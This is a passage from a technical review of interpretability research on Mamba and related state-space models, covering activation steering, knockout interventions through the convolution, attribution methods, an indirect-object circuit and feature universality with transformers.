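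These figures probably overstate what steering would achieve at a layer chosen in advance, because Paulo and colleagues report the layer where the behaviour was most likely for positive multipliers and least likely for negative ones. Random variation between layers could produce the same pattern, and the paper reports no comparison with random vectors. RWKV-5's consistency across layers is better evidence that the steering direction itself matters. The comparison between architectures is also more reliable than the absolute numbers, because Paulo and colleagues selected layers the same way for every model.

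### Steering through the recurrent state

Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state directly. They computed a second steering vector in the same way, but from the average states instead of the average residual vectors, and added it to the state.

Mamba's state carries over from token to token, so adding a steering vector to it once can influence many later tokens. Residual-stream steering, by contrast, usually adds the vector again at every token.

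Steering through the state changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV-5. Combining it with residual-stream steering had a slightly larger effect than either alone, but for every behaviour the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate ones. For survival instinct in Mamba, adding state steering slightly reduced the response. Paulo and colleagues suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state, so the second vector has less additional effect. In Mamba, steering the residual stream can also change the step sizes in later layers, and so change how long a vector added to the state lasts.

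They also steered the text that RWKV-5 generated. They took the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it to the state once, just before the model's response. When asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote it in French. The example shows that a single change to the state can affect a whole response, but not how reliably this works.

### Activation subspace bottlenecks

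Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report larger practical gains in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They argue that Mamba forces information through a few dominant parts of its activations, and that amplifying these parts improves performance.

Most of their analysis used Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers. They chose layer 20 because an entropy measure of the model's parameters peaked there. They then identified 768 "subspaces", which appear to be single coordinates of an activation vector, and selected the 668 whose values varied strongly across inputs. They zeroed each of these separately and measured next-token accuracy. In 435 cases accuracy fell by more than 2%, and they multiplied those subspaces by 5. They multiplied another 155, which had little effect when zeroed, by 2. This amplifies 590 of the 768 subspaces, which does not fit well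 with a bottleneck made up of a few. The activation vector is also the same length as Mamba-130M's residual vector, so they probably scaled the layer's output instead of its recurrent state.

Steering produced a reported average improvement of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. On RULER, which tests long-context abilities, it raised the average score by 5.8 percentage points for Mamba-130M but only 1.7 points for Mamba-2.8B. For Mamba-130M, the reported average improvement is 23.32%, while the reported largest improvement, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, is 17.5%. These two figures are inconsistent unless they use different scales, because an average can't exceed the largest value.

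The controls compare the chosen target with other layers and other coordinates, also on IFEval:

| Steering target in Mamba-130M | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.5% |
| Chosen coordinates in layer 20 | 72.5% |
| Random coordinates in layer 20 | 67.0% |
| High-variance coordinates in layer 20 | 33.5% |
| Layer 19 | 69.0% |
| Layer 21 | 59.0% |

Steering the chosen target does the least damage, but it does not improve accuracy. This conflicts with the 17.5% gain reported for the same benchmark.

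Zeroing the high-variation coordinates in layer 20 together increased next-token accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%, even though zeroing most of them individually reduced it. Mohan and colleagues attribute the gains from both amplifying and zeroing these coordinates to a bottleneck, a fragile layer that concentrates too much information. Neither result is a strong test of that explanation if opposite changes both count as evidence for it.

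They also conclude that Mamba stores factual knowledge in relatively few overlapping subspaces. Ablating the subspaces they linked to knowledge increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 46% to 475% across nine relations. They do not compare this with ablating the same number of random coordinates. In the first layer, the sets of coordinates they identified overlap too much to locate a particular fact. Sets for facts from different relations shared 749 of 768 coordinates on average, slightly more than sets for facts from the same relation.

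As further support for the bottleneck, Mohan and colleagues trained a modified architecture, Stable-Mamba, which scored higher on most long-context tests. They made seven kinds of change without testing them separately, so the gain may have nothing to do with layer 20. Some of the tests are also doubtful. On LongBench v2, they cut the inputs to 256 tokens, and the unmodified Mamba-130M already had 100% accuracy.

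## Cutting the flow of information between tokens in Mamba

Edits to Mamba's facts generalise worse when made after about layer 43, apparently because information about the subject has already moved to later tokens by then. Attention knockout, which cuts the connection between two tokens, would test this directly. Sharma and colleagues tried to adapt it to Mamba in 2024, but concluded that a single connection is hard to cut and used a less precise intervention instead. A year later, Endy and colleagues did cut single connections, and found that facts reach the end of the prompt much as they do in transformers.

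### How the convolution leaks

The implicit attention matrix gives position $k$'s contribution to the recurrence output at token $q$ as a single term, $\alpha_{q,k}x_k$. Subtracting that term removes only part of the information that token $q$ receives from token $k$, because the convolution has already passed some of it to the next three positions, and it still reaches token $q$ through their terms.

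A simplified example has a single channel, no SiLU after the convolution, no decay, and every weight $\alpha$ equal to 1. Token 1 has the value 1, and the convolution passes half of it to position 2. A later token then receives 1 from token 1 through position 1 and 0.5 through position 2, for a total of 1.5. Subtracting the term for position 1 leaves 0.5, a third of token 1's contribution. Subtracting the whole term for position 2 would remove the remaining 0.5, but also what token 2 contributed to that term.

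Without the SiLU, a researcher could also calculate the leftover 0.5 and subtract it. The SiLU prevents this because it is nonlinear. If token 2 has a value of 1, the convolution's output at position 2 is 1.5, and SiLU(1.5) = 1.23. Removing token 1's 0.5 lowers the result to SiLU(1) = 0.73, a difference of 0.50. But SiLU(0.5), the result for token 1's part alone, is only 0.31. Token 1's share therefore depends on the order in which the two parts are added, as with the gates of an LSTM.

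Sharma and colleagues nevertheless tried subtracting the single term $\alpha_{q,k}x_k$. The cut was incomplete, because Mamba-2.8b could often still refer to token $k$ from token $q$ in copying and factual recall tasks. They give no rates for this early test, so we can't tell how incomplete it was.

In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) show how much the convolution can let through. They trained a small model with one Mamba block to judge lung nodules from CT scans divided into 64 patches. The model closes some patches by setting several of their internal values to zero, including the step size. With a step size of zero, a patch's own position writes nothing to the state. When Parveen and Zia left the convolution's input open but kept the other gates closed, replacing the closed patches with noise still changed the model's logits by up to 5.4. When they closed the convolution's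 input and also kept the closed patches out of the final readout, the change was exactly zero in all 15 trained models, even with the step size left open. An image classifier may rely on its convolution more or less than a language model does, but this is the same route that worried Sharma and colleagues.

### Blocking a token from all later tokens

Sharma and colleagues intervened before the convolution, replacing its input $a_k$ with the average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text (mean ablation). The average contains nothing specific to token $k$, so neither the convolution nor the recurrence in that layer can carry information specific to that token. The drawback is that the intervention blocks this information from reaching every later token at once.

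They applied it in windows of ten layers to 700 facts from the six relations they had used for causal tracing. They measured the relative change in the answer's probability, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as −50%.

Blocking the non-subject tokens in the early to middle layers reduced the probability by up to 50%. These tokens express the relation, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that Mamba passes information about the relation forward in those layers.

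Cutting the flow of information from the subject's tokens did the most damage in the early layers, where the model has to combine those tokens to recognise the subject, and at layers 43 to 48, where the recurrence appears to carry information about the subject to later tokens. This matches causal tracing, in which restoring the subject's vector stopped helping after about layer 46.

Sharma and colleagues also blocked the subject's last token alone. This did less harm in the earliest layers, because later layers could still make up for it. The effect was largest around layers 20 and 21, by which point the model seems to need the complete subject. After layer 30, the losses followed the same pattern as when the whole subject was blocked, but were smaller. They suggest that the last token doesn't always hold all the information about a subject. In "Eiffel Tower", for example, the tokens that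 make up "Eiffel" are more informative than "Tower".

The losses have more than one possible cause, because $a_k$ is also the token's own input to the main branch. Replacing it changes what the layer computes at token $k$. In the original Mamba, it also changes the step size there and at the next three positions, and therefore how much the state keeps of earlier tokens. The loss at layers 20 and 21 could come from disrupting the processing of the subject at its own position, rather than from blocking information flow between tokens. Sharma and colleagues interpret it roughly this way, as a sign of enrichment. The 50% loss for the relation is harder to interpret, since it could come from either disrupted processing at its own position or blocked flow between tokens.

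The method also can't show what the last token of the prompt does. In "Michael Jordan professionally played", blocking "Jordan" hides it from both "professionally" and "played". If the answer becomes less likely, "played" may have lost information that comes directly from "Jordan" or information that comes through "professionally". Geva and colleagues could distinguish these cases in GPT models because they blocked only the information going to the last token. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues say they can't make strong claims about the last token.

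### Setting single entries to zero

Endy and colleagues returned to cutting individual connections. To hide a token $k$ from the last token $q$, they set $\alpha_{q,k}$ to zero in every channel of the chosen layers. (Their paper reverses the two indices in places. Here $q$ is always the receiving token.) The recurrent state does not change, so the tokens in between still receive information from token $k$. For Mamba-2, they had to rewrite the layer to build the attention matrix explicitly, which the usual fast code does not do.

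This is the same operation that Sharma and colleagues tried and abandoned, since setting $\alpha_{q,k}$ to zero and subtracting $\alpha_{q,k}x_k$ from the output give the same result. Endy and colleagues do not dispute that the convolution leaks information between tokens. They attribute the difficulty to "convolution and softmax layers", although a Mamba layer contains no softmax and the nonlinearity in question is the SiLU. They defend the simple version of the cut with empirical evidence that it reproduces patterns known from transformers.

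Knockout in Mamba also differs from attention knockout in a transformer because the remaining weights are not rescaled. If a transformer head gives three tokens the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and a researcher blocks the first, the softmax rescales the other two to 0.375 and 0.625. In Mamba they stay at 0.3 and 0.5, and the output loses a term, so the intervention is a zero ablation of one contribution. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that this is unnatural, but argue that the damage is concentrated in particular layers, which suggests that specific information is missing.

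They used 672 facts from CounterFact that all the models in their main comparison answered correctly, and blocked nine layers at a time. The models were Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 in three sizes each (130 million to about 2.8 billion parameters), Falcon-Mamba (a Mamba-1 model with 7 billion parameters), and GPT-2 in three sizes. They later added three Llama 3 models and two Mistral models to check whether GPT-2 was typical of transformers. They also repeated the main test for each model on all the facts it answered correctly, and found similar patterns.

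**Subject tokens.** In every model, hiding the subject from the last token in the later middle layers clearly reduced the answer's probability. In the Mamba models, these layers were at roughly 70% of the model's depth. Layers 43 to 48 of Mamba-2.8b's 64 are at 67% to 75%, so the two papers agree closely on the depth at which the subject's information moves.

GPT-2 depended on relation tokens most in its first layers and progressively less after that. The Mamba models depended on them significantly only in later layers. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, hiding the relation tokens from the last token in late layers lowered the answer's probability, but doing so in the very last windows raised that probability.

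Hiding the first token did marked damage in GPT-2 and in nearly all the Llama 3 and Mistral models, but little in Mamba. In Llama 3 and Mistral, the effect was greatest in the final layers. For example, on the prompt "Where is South by Southwest? It is located in", GPT-2 relied strongly on the first word, but neither version of Mamba did. A likely reason is that softmax makes a transformer's attention weights sum to one, so a head with no useful token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. It often puts it on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. Mamba's weights have no such constraint and can all be close to zero.

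Mamba may still treat such tokens specially in another way. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, describe a "state sink", in which the step size is disproportionately large at boundary tokens such as newlines and the start-of-text marker. Suppressing the output of the Mamba-2 heads with this behaviour raised or lowered the model's loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, a large change, while perturbing the step size changed it by at most 0.16. This is compatible with the finding of Endy and colleagues, who tested whether the last token receives information from the first when the model recalls a fact, because a head can respond strongly to a boundary token without passing anything from it to the end of the prompt.

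Window size affects all these comparisons. A nine-layer window covers 14% of the layers in the largest Mamba-1 model but 37.5% of the 24 layers in the smallest, and blocking hurt the smallest models far more. With smaller windows, the smallest models behaved more like the large ones. In general, wider windows gave larger and smoother effects. GPT-2's dependence on the first token was barely visible when Endy and colleagues blocked one layer at a time.

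### Channels with slow and fast decay

Mamba allows a finer cut than a transformer in one respect, because each channel has its own implicit attention matrix. Endy and colleagues sorted the channels in each layer by how quickly they forget. Between tokens $k$ and $q$, a channel's memory shrinks by the factor

$$\bar{A}^{\,\Delta_{k+1}+\dots+\Delta_q}, \qquad \bar{A} = \exp(A),$$

where a value of $\bar{A}$ close to 1 means that the channel remembers for a long time, and a value close to 0 that it forgets quickly. They called the third of channels with the largest values "context-dependent" and the third with the smallest "context-independent", and cut each group's connections from the subject to the last token.

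Cutting only the slow third of the channels did almost as much damage as cutting all of them, while cutting the fast third did little or nothing. This held for Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, and for the smaller sizes.

The formula partly predicts this result. If the step sizes between the subject and the last token add up to 5, a channel with $\bar{A} = 0.9$ keeps 59% of what it stored, and one with $\bar{A} = 0.1$ keeps 0.001%, so setting the second channel's connection to zero removes almost nothing. But the step sizes depend on the text, and if they added up to only 0.5, the second channel would keep 32%. The experiment therefore suggests that these models don't often use small step sizes to preserve facts in fast-decaying channels.

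It also shows that the information is fairly concentrated, because the remaining third of channels seems to add little to what the slow third carries. When Endy and colleagues cut the relation tokens, the first token or the last token instead of the subject, the slow and fast groups had similar effects. This makes sense for the relation, because its words are usually near the end of the prompt and even a fast channel can carry information over one or two tokens.

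Endy and colleagues call this analysis correlational. The cut is a causal intervention, but they chose the groups by a single property, and slow channels may differ from fast ones in other ways, such as the size of their outputs. Comparing the slow channels with randomly chosen ones that have equally large outputs would help show whether the effect comes from slowness or output size.

### Cutting the last token off from itself

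The strangest result came from zeroing the matrix's diagonal entry $\alpha_{q,q}$, the weight with which the last token reads what it has just written to the state. Doing this in the last nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whether it had been high or low before. Falcon-Mamba's answers also became much more likely. Endy and colleagues saw no such rise when they cut the same entry in Mamba-2, and Llama 3 and Mistral hardly depended on the corresponding attention weight.

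Endy and colleagues traced the rise to the last layer alone by narrowing the window to one layer. They leave the explanation to future work.

The cut in the last layer may simply make Mamba more confident in its top answer, so the result doesn't show that this layer suppresses facts stored in Mamba. The test used only prompts for which the model's top answer was already right, so anything that increases its confidence in that answer will push the probability of the right answer towards 1. For example, if the three best candidates have logits of 3, 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 67%. If removing part of the last layer's output made all the logits five times as large, the first would have a probability of 99%, though the model would have recalled nothing new. On this account, the last layer normally spreads probability over several plausible continuations, and the cut stops it from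 doing so. Running the same test on prompts that Mamba-1 answers wrongly would show whether this explanation is right. If the probabilities of the wrong answers also rise to nearly 1, the cut increases confidence rather than improving recall.

The cut also removes information from recent relation words, because a convolution mixes the last four tokens into the recurrence input $x_q$, whose weight is set to zero. Some of the same mixture can still reach the output through Mamba's direct term $Dx_q$, which is not part of the matrix. Neither fact explains why Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 differ, since both have the convolution and the direct term.

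### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The two interventions close different routes out of token $k$:

| Route within one layer | Mean ablation (Sharma and colleagues) | Zeroed entry (Endy and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| From position $k$'s term in the state to the last token | Closed | Closed |
| From position $k$'s term to the tokens in between | Closed | Open |
| Through the convolution to the next three positions | Closed | Open |
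| Through the step size and the read and write weights | Closed, but with side effects on other tokens | Open |
| Token $k$'s own main-branch output | Disrupted | Unchanged |
| Token $k$'s residual vector and gate | Open | Open |

The last row is a leak across layers that both methods share with attention knockout in transformers.

The open convolution route in the second column matters less for the subject than the example with 0.5 and 1.5 suggests, because Endy and colleagues cut all the subject's tokens together. If tokens 1 and 2 both belong to the subject, cutting position 2's entry also removes what token 1 leaks into that position. Only leaks past the end of the subject remain. In the earlier example, if these two tokens make up the subject and each has a value of 1, their total contribution is 3 and the cut leaves 0.5, a sixth instead of a third. How far a leak extends also depends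 on the trained weights, and the 370-million-parameter Mamba appears to leave one of the convolution's four slots unused.

This partly reconciles Endy and colleagues' success with the failed test. An incomplete cut can substantially lower the answer's probability while the model still often produces the answer. Leaks make a cut look weaker than it is, so they can't cause the drop that Endy and colleagues found at 70% depth. Mean ablation has the opposite fault, because it damages more than the connections of interest. Both methods still point to the same layers, so the late movement of the subject's information is the best-supported result here.

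The results do seem to disagree about the relation. Sharma and colleagues found large losses in the early to middle layers, while Endy and colleagues found that the last token depends on the relation only in later layers. Both could be true if the relation's words first combine with one another and the last token reads the result afterwards. Mean ablation would disrupt that first step, but cutting the flow to the last token would not. The early subject valley has the same explanation, since the model assembles "Michael Jordan" before the last token is involved.

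But the convolution could also hide an early effect in Endy and colleagues' test. In their example "Beats Music is owned by", "is" and "owned" are within three positions of "by", so the convolution carries both words to the last position in every layer, whatever happens to their entries in the matrix. A transformer has no such other route, so the test would fully show GPT-2's early dependence on the relation but might not fully show Mamba's. The contrast between the architectures is therefore less certain for the relation than for the first token, which is usually further away. In their limitations, Endy and colleagues list the convolution among the operations that don't move information between tokens, which may be why they don't discuss this possibility.

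### Splitting the convolution by token

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, deal with the convolution by approximation. The method measures how much each token contributes to a layer's output at another token. The convolution is a plain sum, so they can split its output by source token, and the only obstacle is the SiLU. They apply the SiLU to each part separately and add the results, as if $\mathrm{SiLU}(u+v)$ equalled $\mathrm{SiLU}(u) + \mathrm{SiLU}(v)$. Leaving out the direct term, token $k$'s contribution to the recurrence output at token $q$ is then

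$$y_{q\leftarrow k} \approx \sum_{m=0}^{3} \alpha_{q,k+m}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(w_m a_k),$$

where $w_m$ is the convolution's weight for a token $m$ positions back and terms beyond position $q$ count as zero. The sum collects token $k$'s share from all four positions that the convolution spreads it over. The method then passes each share through the gate and the output projection.

In the example with the SiLU, position 2 holds 1.23. The approximation assigns 0.31 to token 1 and 0.73 to token 2, which add up to only 1.04. Pitorro and Treviso also tried replacing the SiLU with simple polynomials, but applying the SiLU to each part gave the smallest error in every layer. In a Mamba-2 model with 48 layers, the average error rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. They don't give these errors as a share of the layer's output, so we can tell where the approximation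 is worse but not how bad it is.

The approximation is still more accurate than the implicit attention matrix alone. Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, a task in which the source of each copied token is known. They scored how well each method ranked the true sources above other tokens, with 1 as a perfect score. In Mamba-2, the best version of LaTIM scored 0.98 and the matrix scored 0.79. In Mamba-1, the difference was much smaller, 0.88 against 0.84. LaTIM also accounts for the gate and the output projection, so the gain does not come from the convolution alone.

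They then continued training the Mamba-2 model while gradually phasing out the SiLU after the convolution, the nonlinearity that makes exact subtraction impossible. The error fell to exactly zero. On German-to-English translation, the changed model scored 83.3 on COMET, a measure of translation quality, compared with 83.6 for a model that had the same extra training and kept its SiLU. At least on this task, the SiLU adds very little to the model's performance. But the result applies to retrained models, and most researchers want to explain an existing one.

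LaTIM measures contributions but does not remove them. It also treats the step sizes and the read and write weights as fixed, so it leaves out any influence a token has by changing what the layer retains.

An intervention may not need to split the SiLU, because it only requires the value without token 1, which is 0.73, and not token 1's share of 1.23, which has no unique answer. A researcher could run a layer twice, once normally and once with $a_k$ replaced by its mean, then take the recurrence output at token $q$ from the second run and every other token's output from the first. This would block all of token $k$'s routes to token $q$ through the convolution and the recurrence in that layer, without changing the outputs of the tokens in between. Like mean ablation, it would still change the step sizes in the original Mamba, which would alter how much of the earlier tokens reaches token $q$.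 Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Endy and colleagues tried this, though it needs only one extra pass through each layer and would show whether Mamba's last token makes no use of the relation in the early layers.

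## A circuit for naming the indirect object in Mamba

Mamba's short convolution makes it harder for researchers to cut the connection between two tokens. In July 2024, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that it is also part of the mechanism for naming the indirect object. They studied a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, numbered 0 to 47, on a task that earlier researchers had used to find a circuit in GPT-2 Small. Much of the transfer of names between tokens happens in layer 39, where the convolution moves each name one position forward before the layer stores it.

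### The task

In the GPT-2 version of the task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads pass this information to the last token, where they reduce the name-mover heads' attention to John. The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. This circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names. Knocking out all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

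Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used prompts with three names because they considered two-name prompts too simple and the results from them misleading. For example, the correct completion of "Then, Anna, Ben and Clara went to the park. Anna and Ben gave a book to" is "Clara". They chose the smallest Mamba model that does the task well, with about 96% accuracy.

The experiments used five kinds of corrupted prompt. Three replace the answer, in the first, second or third position, with a new name. For example, if Dan replaces Clara, the answer becomes "Dan". The other two change which names the second sentence repeats. For example, if it begins "Anna and Clara gave", the answer becomes "Ben".

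Replacing Clara with Dan leaves the pattern of repetition unchanged, since Anna and Ben occur twice in both prompts. A patch between these prompts can therefore show where the model carries the answer's identity, but not where it detects the repeated names.

Most of the experiments use resample ablation, putting activations from the corrupted run into the clean run, so a large effect means that the model needed the activation. With $D$ standing for the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted one, the score is

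$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{|D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}|}.$$

A score of 1 means the model behaves as it does on the clean prompt, and a score of 0 means it behaves as it does on the corrupted one. If $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after a patch, the score is 6/8 = 0.75.

### Finding the important layers

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first replaced the input to one layer at one token position. Patching layers 0 and 39 changed the score most.

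They then removed whole layers by setting their outputs to zero. They measured the probability of the right name relative to four candidate names, which is 83% in the intact model. Again, the model needed layers 0 and 39. But when they removed layers one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least damage, they could remove about half of the layers with little loss of accuracy. GPT-2 Small was also robust to this procedure, so the robustness isn't peculiar to recurrent models.

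Neither experiment shows whether a layer moves information between tokens or only processes each token in place. To find out, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced what each layer passes between tokens by patching its convolution input at every position. They started with all 48 layers patched, then repeatedly restored the layer that improved accuracy most until accuracy reached about 90%. They ran a separate search for each combination of template and corruption.

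Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set, and the search always restored layer 39 first. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, so in most cases it seems to matter because it processes each name at its own position. All the names were single tokens, so the test can't show whether layer 0 also combines the tokens of longer names.

For the three corruptions that keep the pattern of repetition, the patch could leave the detection of repeats intact, because both prompts repeat the same names. Layer 15 was still needed for these corruptions, which suggests that it does more than detect repeats. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not investigate this further.

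A greedy search also may not find the smallest set, because each choice depends on the layers already restored. It could overlook two layers that improve accuracy only when restored together.

### Names move one position forward

To see what layer 39 stores, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso compared each position's contribution to the recurrent state with the state at other positions. The contributions that lasted came from the token after each name. In the example, these tokens are the comma after "Anna", the "and" after "Ben" and the "went" after "Clara".

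Either an earlier layer or layer 39's convolution copied each name to the next token. Patching the convolution's four slots separately, one for each relative position, can distinguish these cases. At "went", the slot for the current token would matter if an earlier layer had already moved "Clara" there, and the slot for the previous token would matter if the convolution moved it. The slot for the previous token had the effect, so the shift happens inside layer 39.

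The slot for the token three positions back was always zero, so the convolution in this model reaches only two tokens back instead of three. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suspect a bug in the code that trained the model.

When a name had several tokens, the lasting contribution came from the position after the name's first token, and entities other than names showed the same pattern. These observations are based on similarities between vectors rather than on interventions, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso warn against relying on them too heavily.

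### Swapping one name for another

If layer 39 reads a name at the token after it, changing the recurrence input there should change the answer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran the model on many prompts and averaged the recurrence input at that token, separately for each name and each of the five places where a name can occur. Each average covered 50 to 100 values. To turn Clara into Dan, they subtracted one average and added the other:

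$$x' = x - \bar{x}_{\text{Clara}} + \bar{x}_{\text{Dan}}.$$

This gave the new name a higher logit than the original name more than 95% of the time. Replacing $x$ with Dan's average worked adequately but less well, probably because it also discards the vector's other information about the prompt.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that layer 39 represents names linearly. The edit supports this for the recurrence input, where adding a fixed difference is enough to change the name. It is weaker evidence about the recurrent state, because in the original Mamba the recurrence input also sets the step size and the read and write weights. The edit may therefore change how the layer stores the name as well as which name it stores.

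An average from any of the first three places also worked in the other two, so layer 39 doesn't seem to depend on whether Clara came first or third. But the stored vectors may contain the position, with other parts of the model compensating when it is wrong. In GPT-2 Small, the position of the repeated name mattered more than its identity for steering the name movers, so the two models may rule out repeated names differently.

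Averages from first mentions worked much less well for second mentions, and vice versa. The representation of a name therefore already differs between its first and second occurrence when it reaches layer 39. The layer's own convolution can't easily produce this difference, because from "gave" it reaches back to "Ben" and "and", but not to the full stop between the two sentences. Its window does include the next word, which is "gave" instead of "went". However, the next word doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the first three names are interchangeable even though they are followed by a comma, "and" and "went". Some earlier layer must have compared the tokens, but the experiments do not identify which layer did this or how.

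### Where layer 39 sends the answer

Replacing layer 39's recurrent state changed the answer at every token position from the one after the altered name to the last. The architecture doesn't separate information about that name from the rest of the state, but because the two prompts differ only in that name, patching the whole state mainly changes what the layer has kept about it.

Layer 39 could still be passing the name to several tokens before the last one. To check, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the layer's output instead of its state, one position at a time, and found that only the output at the last token mattered. This suggests that the layer reads each name at the token after it, carries it in its state, and adds the relevant information to the residual stream at the end of the prompt.

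### Scoring edges at each position

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also used edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge in a graph. The graph's 50 nodes are the token embeddings, the 48 layers and the model's final output. Each node has an edge to every later one, which makes 1,225 edges.

These edges connect layers through the residual stream, which keeps tokens separate, so what layer 15 adds at "went" reaches layer 39's input only at "went". Information moves between tokens only inside a node, where the graph can't show it. In the GPT-2 circuit, each node is an attention head, and its attention weights show which tokens it reads. Treating a Mamba layer as a single node doesn't show which tokens the layer reads.

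The usual method adds up an edge's score over all token positions. The positional version keeps a separate score for each position $t$:

$$s_{i\to j,\,t} = \big(o_{i,t}^{\text{corr}} - o_{i,t}\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial r_{j,t}},$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is layer $i$'s output, $r_{j,t}$ is layer $j$'s input and $M$ is the task score. The researcher then averages over prompts. If an edge scores 0.6 at "Clara" and −0.5 at the last token, the usual total is 0.1 and the edge looks unimportant, while the positional scores keep both effects visible. In return, position $t$ has to play the same role in every prompt, which restricts the method to templates whose names line up.

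To improve the estimate, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used integrated gradients, averaging scores from several runs in which they applied the patch only partly. They ranked the edges and searched for the smallest number that still gave 85% accuracy.

The resulting graph contains 184 of the 195 possible connections from earlier layers to layer 39 at the five names. Seven layers between 28 and 38 also feed layer 39 at the last token. Most layers receive the names directly from the embeddings or from layer 0, but layers 41 to 47 receive none from either. The graph confirms that layer 39 is a bottleneck, but nearly everything before layer 39 is connected to it, so the graph doesn't reveal an algorithm with distinct steps like the one in GPT-2 Small.

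The graph also contains edges that leave layer 39 at positions other than the last, such as "gave", which seems to contradict the finding that only the last token matters. These edges had very low scores, and cutting all of them reduced accuracy from 85.2% to 83.8% and the normalised logit difference from 0.877 to 0.873. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the edges may be mostly spurious, or that the model may have backup routes that take over when these edges are cut. The low scores are consistent with both explanations, because an edge that others can replace also scores low.

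### Looking inside the layers

To find out which parts of each layer the task uses, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first ran edge attribution patching without positions, which gave a graph with 85% accuracy. They then split each remaining layer into its convolution slots, recurrence and gate branch, and ran ACDC on what was left. Syed and colleagues suggest using the two methods in this order.

The final circuit reached 88% accuracy on new prompts, with a normalised logit difference of 0.84, and again contained the shift in layer 39's convolution. Accuracy rose because ACDC's threshold for deleting an edge was very low, so it deleted mainly edges that hurt performance.

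Such edges are still part of how the model works. GPT-2 Small has heads that consistently lower the logit of the correct name, and *Interpretability in the Wild* includes them in its circuit. A search that rewards accuracy tends to discard components like these, so the Mamba circuit can do most of the task but may leave out parts that the full model uses.

The GPT-2 study also tested its circuit for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. For some sets of heads, the results differed by up to 87% of the original logit difference, even though the circuit on its own had seemed faithful. The Mamba circuit has not passed a comparable test. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists backup and negative behaviour among the things that circuit discovery algorithms handle badly, so the automated searches do not establish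 that the Mamba circuit is complete.

### Similar features in Mamba and transformers

Three months later, in *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) asked more generally whether Mamba and transformers learn the same things. They first compared features using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, or features, respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or a website address.

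Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of two models: Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, and a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and 24 layers. Both models were trained on the same text and use the same tokenizer. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own over a million tokens.

The best correlation averaged 0.74. Picking the best of nearly 590,000 candidates will produce some high correlations anyway, so this average needs a comparison. The average was 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba. Matching features also tended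 to occur at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 5 was most likely to have its match around Mamba's layer 10. Repeating the comparison with RWKV gave similar but slightly lower results.

The features with the highest correlations are mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, such as an opening bracket, which any model trained to predict the same text will probably learn to recognise. For more complex features, the correlation is usually between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both features seem to respond to the same theme. The comparison shows that the two architectures represent much of the same content, but they could still compute their shared features differently.

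### The same shift in an induction circuit

Wang and colleagues therefore also looked for a circuit and chose induction, in which a model predicts "B" after a second "A" because "A B" appeared earlier in the sequence. They used path patching on random sequences with 8 to 128 tokens between the two A's and worked backwards from the output.

Wang and colleagues first replaced each layer's recurrent state just before the second A with the state from a sequence in which a different token followed the first A. In layer 17, this lowered the logit of B by 8.1 to 10.2. Layer 20 had the next largest effect at short distances, about 2. They treat the other layers as mostly irrelevant, although layer 12 had a larger effect than layer 20 at distances of 64 and 128 tokens.

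They then patched two sites inside layer 17 at single positions:

| What was replaced in layer 17 | Fall in B's logit: at first A | At first B | At the token after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence input (B changed) | 0 | About 0 | 9.1 to 16.8 |
| Convolution input (B changed) | 0 | 9.1 to 15.2 | About 0 |
| Convolution input (A changed) | 8.3 to 11.4 | −0.7 to 1.5 | About 0 |

Before the convolution, the information about A and B is at their own positions. The convolution moves the relevant information about B to the next token, which isn't part of the pattern, and combines it there with information about A. The layer stores both in its state and can use A to retrieve B when A occurs again. Mamba does these steps in one layer, whereas transformers need two attention heads in different layers.

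The table also shows why a claim that information is "at" a token in Mamba has to specify the site within the layer. Patching the recurrence input at B makes that position look irrelevant, but replacing the convolution's input at the same token in the same layer nearly destroys the prediction.

This matters for Endy and colleagues' knockout experiments when the subject is a single token. If a layer stores that token's information one position later, on the first relation word, cutting the subject's own entry would miss it.

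### How well the two studies agree

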